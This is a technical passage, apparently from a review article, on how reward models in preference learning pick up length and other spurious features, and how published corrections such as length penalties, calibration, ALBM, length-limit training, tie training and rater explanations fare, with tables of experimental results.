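The penalty also had little padding to remove. Training without it added only 12 tokens to the average answer, partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. With λ = 8, answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment therefore tested a strong penalty on a policy with a mild length problem, a case where the derivation would predict harm. It doesn't show what the same penalty would do to a policy that had learned to pad heavily.

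A length penalty might also favour sycophantic answers, because answers that tell people they were right tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, but the test there measured a different behaviour: how often the model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it. The model did this so often before training that it had little room to get worse.

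### Two corrections tested on answers to the same prompt

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models: the probe subtraction from *One Bias After Another*, and the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small language model, then selected each reward model's highest-scoring answer before and after correction.

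The calibration reduced the correlation between score and length on the usual measure, which pools answers to different prompts, but not within prompts. Averaged over the five reward models, the size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

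Suppose two answers to a factual question have 40 and 60 words and both score 1, while two essays have 400 and 420 words and both score 3. Length makes no difference within either pair, but across all four responses the score rises by about 0.0055 points per word. Subtracting that trend gives the shorter response in each pair a lead of 0.11 points, so the correction creates a bias against length.

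The win rates below compare the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before it, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After calibration | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after probe subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
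| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Probe subtraction helped most with the reward model that most favoured long answers, and did harm with the one that already favoured shorter answers. On school mathematics, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and barely changed that of the others. Calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. These results broadly fit the derivation, in which a correction is more likely to help when padding has more influence on the scores. The smallest Skywork model is an exception, because it improved after calibration despite acquiring a marked preference for short answers.

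Most of the differences are small. Three of the researchers, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also developed the probe method. The team used the calibration with its default settings, and the original calibration paper reports better results, including an average gain of 2.93 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. Lamparth and colleagues did not check which other features changed in the selected answers, so they can't say whether the failures are overcorrection or substitution.

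### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own tests of calibration and probe subtraction. Another twelve reported better answers from the corrected policy but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. For the remaining thirteen, the published evidence doesn't show whether quality rose or fell.

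*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) adds a length penalty to DPO. On a summarization task with β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% with either of the two penalty strengths. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, but the original paper describes it as not significant. Each result comes from a single training run, and the changes at other values of β were within the margin of error.

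Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a length correction, and it lost to the uncorrected policy more often than it won. As in the experiment with λ = 8, the correction pushed answers below their original length, from an average of 198 tokens before preference training to 125.

A correction may still have worked even if nobody has shown that it succeeded cleanly. Clean success is hard to show because a developer must demonstrate that quality rose and that no other spurious feature changed, and nobody can list every spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's answers, using two or more starting policies of different origins, and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores.

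### When a penalty helps

The case for a penalty is strongest when a policy has already learned to pad its answers. In the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, 98% of the rise in reward came from longer answers. A reward model like this is close to the v = 9 case, where even a crude correction brings the score closer to quality. The developer can also apply a penalty without collecting new labels.

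Human judgments support this in at least one case. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains a small model alongside the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discards the small model before training the policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and its answers were shorter. This comparison is better evidence than a length-controlled win rate, which favors shorter answers by design.

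A developer who doesn't know how much of the link comes from padding can try part of a correction before applying all of it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend such a sweep whenever a correction fails to improve quality. The derivation gives these correlations with quality for different shares of the full deduction:

| Share of the deduction | b = 0.3, v = 1 | b = 0.3, v = 9 | b = 0, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
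| None | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

In the first column, half the deduction is nearly perfect, but the full deduction does serious harm. In the second column, about three-quarters of the deduction is best, though the full deduction is still much better than none. In the last column, raters give no credit for padding, so length is only a sign of content and any deduction makes the score worse.

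With real answers, the developer would have to use each version of the reward model for training or selection, then measure the quality of the resulting answers. The judge of quality must not share the reward model's biases. If the judge also favours padding, the sweep will pick too small a deduction, and if the judge's scores are adjusted for length, it may pick one that is too large.

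## Corrections that depend on the request and the content

Tuning the size of a length deduction still applies the same deduction to every request, which will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Newer methods try to remove credit for padding while keeping credit for length that helps. They distinguish the two using the prompt, explicit length limits, pairs of equally good answers, or raters' explanations of their choices.

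### Letting the prompt set the weight on length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they suppressed length equally for every prompt. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one.

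Their method, ALBM, adds three small components to the language model inside a reward model:

1. One component gives the answer a quality score. Training penalizes any correlation between this score and the number of tokens.
2. Another gives the answer a length score. Training encourages this score to rise with the number of tokens.
3. The last component reads only the prompt and produces a weight.

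The final score is then

score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

The researchers trained ALBM on WebGPT and compared it with an ordinary reward model and two other corrections. One balances the data so that chosen answers are longer as often as they are shorter. The other, ODIN, also learns a quality score and a length score but discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Error rate when raters chose the longer answer | Error rate when raters chose the shorter answer |
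|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ALBM lost less accuracy on the pairs where the longer answer had won. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral", but the names depend only on which answer the rater preferred. If a rater chose B over A, the pair counts as length-sensitive even though B's extra words contain no advice. The table therefore doesn't show whether the prompt component recognizes requests that need a long answer.

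A second test addresses that question more directly. Using questions from four forums (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice), the researchers lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a reward model relies on length. ALBM generally relied more on length in forums where length correlated more strongly with human ratings, while ODIN relied on it little in all four. However, four forums is a small sample, and the human raters may have favored padding.

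The gain in accuracy was also inconsistent. ALBM beat the two other corrections in all five combinations of dataset and base model, but it fell below the ordinary reward model in three of them, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The results for trained policies were more encouraging. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected policy and lost 28%. Its answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261. The policy trained on balanced data, the case of overcorrection mentioned earlier, won 25% and lost 45%.

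ALBM learns its weights from the preference labels, so if raters skim answers to repair questions and choose the longer one, the prompt component will learn that length matters for those questions. The prompt component also gives B and C the same weight, because both answer the same prompt. Only the quality score can distinguish the pad checks from filler.

### Training on explicit length limits

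A prompt often leaves the desired length open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The right length may depend on whether the user is reading on a phone or a laptop. The paper therefore adds an explicit length limit to the prompt and adjusts the label to match.

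Suppose a rater chose a 50-word answer over a 20-word one. The method makes two new pairs from this choice. In one, the prompt asks for 60 words or less, which both answers satisfy, so the longer one still wins. In the other, the limit falls between the two lengths, say at 35 words, so the longer answer breaks it and the shorter one wins. If the rater had chosen the shorter answer, it would win under both limits. The method produced 5,954 new pairs for DPO from 3,200 original ones. This training was useful because models of the time often exceeded length limits. A GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024 did so on 49% of 802 test prompts.

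These labels put the length limit above everything else, so a wrong answer of 20 words would also beat C under the 35-word limit. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on an extended version of this data. The models quickly learned to enforce limits but became worse at judging quality.

They also found that ordinary reward models' choices depended little on the prompt. When they replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt", six reward models still matched the raters' choices in 58–65% of pairs, about as often as with the real prompts. Each model made the same choice with and without the real prompt at least 88% of the time.

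Their remedy is to compare one answer under two prompts, instead of two answers under one prompt:

1. Take a chosen answer, such as C, and write a version of the prompt with a limit that the answer breaks, such as 30 words or less. Train the reward model to score C higher under the original prompt.
2. Take a rejected answer, such as A, and write a version of the prompt with a limit that the answer meets. Train the reward model to score A higher under the new prompt.
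3. Add these comparisons to the original preference pairs.

Because the answer is identical on both sides, neither its advice nor its padding can explain the label. Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because a reward model trained on only the first kind can learn that any limit in a prompt lowers the score, and one trained on only the second can learn that any limit raises it. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy fell below 50% on length limits and to between 50% and 59% on quality.

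For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, making the better answer shorter in one version and longer in the other. A model that judged only by length would score 50%. Across six base models, ordinary training scored 54–61%, ODIN 56–68% and the new method 70–73%. The researchers also adapted the method to DPO. With four base models, the resulting policies won 45–64% of comparisons with their starting models, against 28–46% for ordinary DPO, and their answers were shorter. Ordinary DPO was a weak baseline here, since its policies won fewer than half of these comparisons.

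It is not obvious why practice with length limits should improve judgments of quality. Suppose a reward model gives B a bonus of 0.41 points for its padding under every prompt. In the new comparisons, the bonus appears on both sides and cancels, so these comparisons create no pressure to reduce it, while the original pairs still favor it. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model trained explicitly on length relies on it less as a hidden cue. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The test also relies on GPT-4o to change length without changing meaning, and the largest models tested had 8 billion parameters. Finally, training a reward model to apply limits doesn't train it to judge how long an answer should be when the user gives no limit, as with the brake question.

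### Two routes that more data leaves open

The original pairs cause the problem, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse how in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They assume that a score is a weighted sum of features, some that determine quality and others that are spurious, and examine what weights DPO would find with unlimited data.

Take the simplest case, with one quality feature and one spurious feature. For each pair, let q be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let s be the same difference for the spurious feature. If score differences are small, the weight on the spurious feature is proportional to

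E[q²] × E[s] − E[q × s] × E[q],

where E is the average over all pairs. This expression contains two routes to a non-zero weight.

If chosen answers are longer on average, E[s] is above zero. In pairs of A and B, q is always 0, so B's lead of 0.41 points comes entirely from this difference in averages.

**Correlation with real differences in quality.** Suppose that in half the pairs the better answer is better by 2 units and 30 words longer, while in the other half it is better by 1 unit and 30 words shorter. Raters ignore length and choose the better answer 60% of the time in both halves. Chosen answers are then no longer than rejected ones on average, so E[s] is zero. But the labels require the same lead of 0.405 points in both halves, even though the difference in quality is twice as large in one of them. The best fit gives 0.27 points per unit of quality and deducts 0.135 points for every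 30 words:

2 × 0.27 − 0.135 = 0.405 and 1 × 0.27 + 0.135 = 0.405.

The model now penalizes length, although no rater did. Reliance on a spurious feature can therefore mean a deduction as well as a bonus.

The two terms can also cancel. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with quality as the only input, length would get no weight. This is why the weight in the theorem is "generically" non-zero, meaning non-zero except in special cases.

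*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team, reports that more data also failed to help a small neural network. The team trained the network on artificial pairs and tested it on pairs where the spurious correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Adding pairs that should tie

The team's remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and labels the winner at random. Because the answers are equally good, q is zero, so q × s is also zero and the pairs add nothing to the correlation. Random labels make the average of s zero, so the pairs add nothing to the difference in averages either. Crome's neutral pairs use a similar idea.

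A tie pair also counteracts any reliance that the other pairs have created. Suppose the model gives B a lead of 1 point over A. If the random label names B, training pushes the lead up with a force of 0.27, the probability the model gave to A. If the label names A, training pushes the lead down with a force of 0.73, the probability the model gave to B. The average push is downward until the lead reaches zero.

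Training on ties reduces a model's reliance on a spurious feature but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose B beats A in 60% of the pairs in a dataset, which gives B a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. Adding an equal number of A–B ties, each counted as half a win, lowers B's win rate to 55% and its lead to 0.20. With three times as many ties as original pairs, the lead falls to 0.10.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama language model by having it choose between two invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as the building's age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the training data. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it. The post also gives results for ties whose spurious features differed only a little.

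| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties barely reduced accuracy when the correlation held and raised it a great deal when the correlation was reversed. Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of extra data doesn't explain why their results differed. However, the researchers knew which features were spurious because they had built the dataset. The model also only picked one of two options, and accuracy on fixed pairs can't establish that a correction works, since it doesn't show how tie training affects the answers a policy writes.

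### Choosing the ties that the model separates most

Some ties are more useful than others. If the model already gives both answers the same score, training on the pair changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues use this fact to choose a small number of ties from a large pool:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Use it to score both answers in every available tie.
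3. Keep the ties with the largest difference in score, whichever answer is ahead.
4. Train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

Under the paper's assumptions, the expected reduction in spurious reliance from a tie with a score difference of m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as m grows. A difference of 2 points should therefore help about 3.3 times as much as a difference of 1. The assumptions are that scores are weighted sums of features, that the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution resembling the one in the ordinary data, and that the added ties have little total weight.

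The researchers tested the rule on the hotel task and on an emoji task. In the emoji task, the preferred answer was always the safer of the two. The safer answer usually had more emojis than the other in training but fewer in the test. The ties paired each safe answer with a copy that had no emojis.

| Ties added | Hotels, correlation reversed | Emojis, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
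| 500 with the largest differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, and on emojis, 500 selected ties did. The rule also did about as well as one that takes more compute because it estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients, and did better than it on emojis.

Real ties would make the rule riskier. Suppose a hurried rater reads only the first 20 words of A and D, which are identical, and rates the two answers equally good. A reward model that has learned about oil and brake pads might score D three points below A. The formula would then give this false tie about 33 times the value of a true tie between A and B, whose scores differ by 0.41. The rule would pick the false tie first, and training would push the model to score the dangerous answer the same as the safe one. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers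 built every tie themselves. They acknowledge that using natural data would require edits that reliably preserve the text's quality.

### What a tie between A and B asserts

Labelling A and B a tie asserts that B's 30 words of padding make the answer neither better nor worse. This is a stronger claim than saying raters couldn't decide between them.

The claim that A and B are equally good is false if the reader's time counts, because B takes longer to read. The tie removes the bonus for padding but adds no deduction. A developer could instead always label A the winner. However, according to the post, the loss on such labels keeps falling as the deduction grows, so the model can end up averse to the feature. These labels also require the developer to name the feature in advance, whereas varied ties can reduce reliance on features nobody has thought of.

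The claim is also false if the padding helps some readers. Suppose half the people who ask about squealing brakes are nervous beginners who value the reassurance in B at 0.8 points, and the other half are experienced cyclists who find it tiresome to the same degree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the beginners choose B 69% of the time and the experienced cyclists 31% of the time. Together they choose it half the time, so the labels look like a tie. Treating A–B pairs as ties would train the reward model to score reassurance as making no difference to anyone. If a later user writes, "I'm scared of touching my brakes", the reward model may give no credit for the reassurance this user needs.

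Developers can collect ties by letting raters mark two answers as about equally good. According to the post, some companies seem to do this already but leave those pairs out of training. A developer could also ask a language model to change an answer without changing its quality, much as Kim, Oh and Lee did with length, and have raters check the result. Both methods depend on the raters' judgment. In the discussion under the post, the team accepts that if careful inspection is the best check available, tie training cannot correct errors that such inspection would miss. It can still reduce reliance on whatever impresses people at a glance.

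### Asking raters for reasons or separate scores

A rater's reason for a choice gives information similar to a tie, because it implies that the features it leaves out did not decide the choice. Hwang and colleagues, whose robot learned from explanations that a box's size mattered and its colour did not, use this implication in training. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, and the method splits each option's score into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to predict the choice. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference between the two options' remainders, in effect treating the options as tied on everything except the stated reason.

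A reason such as "avoids collisions" applies to many tasks, so what the model learns from it can carry over to new ones. On tasks the reward model had not seen, policies trained with this method performed up to twice as well as those trained with the alternatives. The looser version suits cases where many reasons could explain a choice. It requires only that the part along the stated reason account for more of the difference than the rest does.

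The method inherits any mistake in the stated reason. If a rater chose B over A "because it's more thorough", the method would credit thoroughness. The language model may represent thoroughness in much the same way as length, in which case the reason would reinforce the bias toward length.

Raters could instead score correctness and style separately. They might give A and B the same score for correctness but B a higher score for style. The developer could then decide how much style should count, or use pairs with equal correctness but unequal style as ties.

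This works only if raters can give the two scores independently, and earlier experiments suggest that they often can't. Padding raised the coverage ratings of referees' reports, and crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive text. A mechanic would give C and D different scores for correctness, but a cyclist who doesn't know what oil does to brake pads might give them the same score. A developer looking for ties would then add the pair to the training data.
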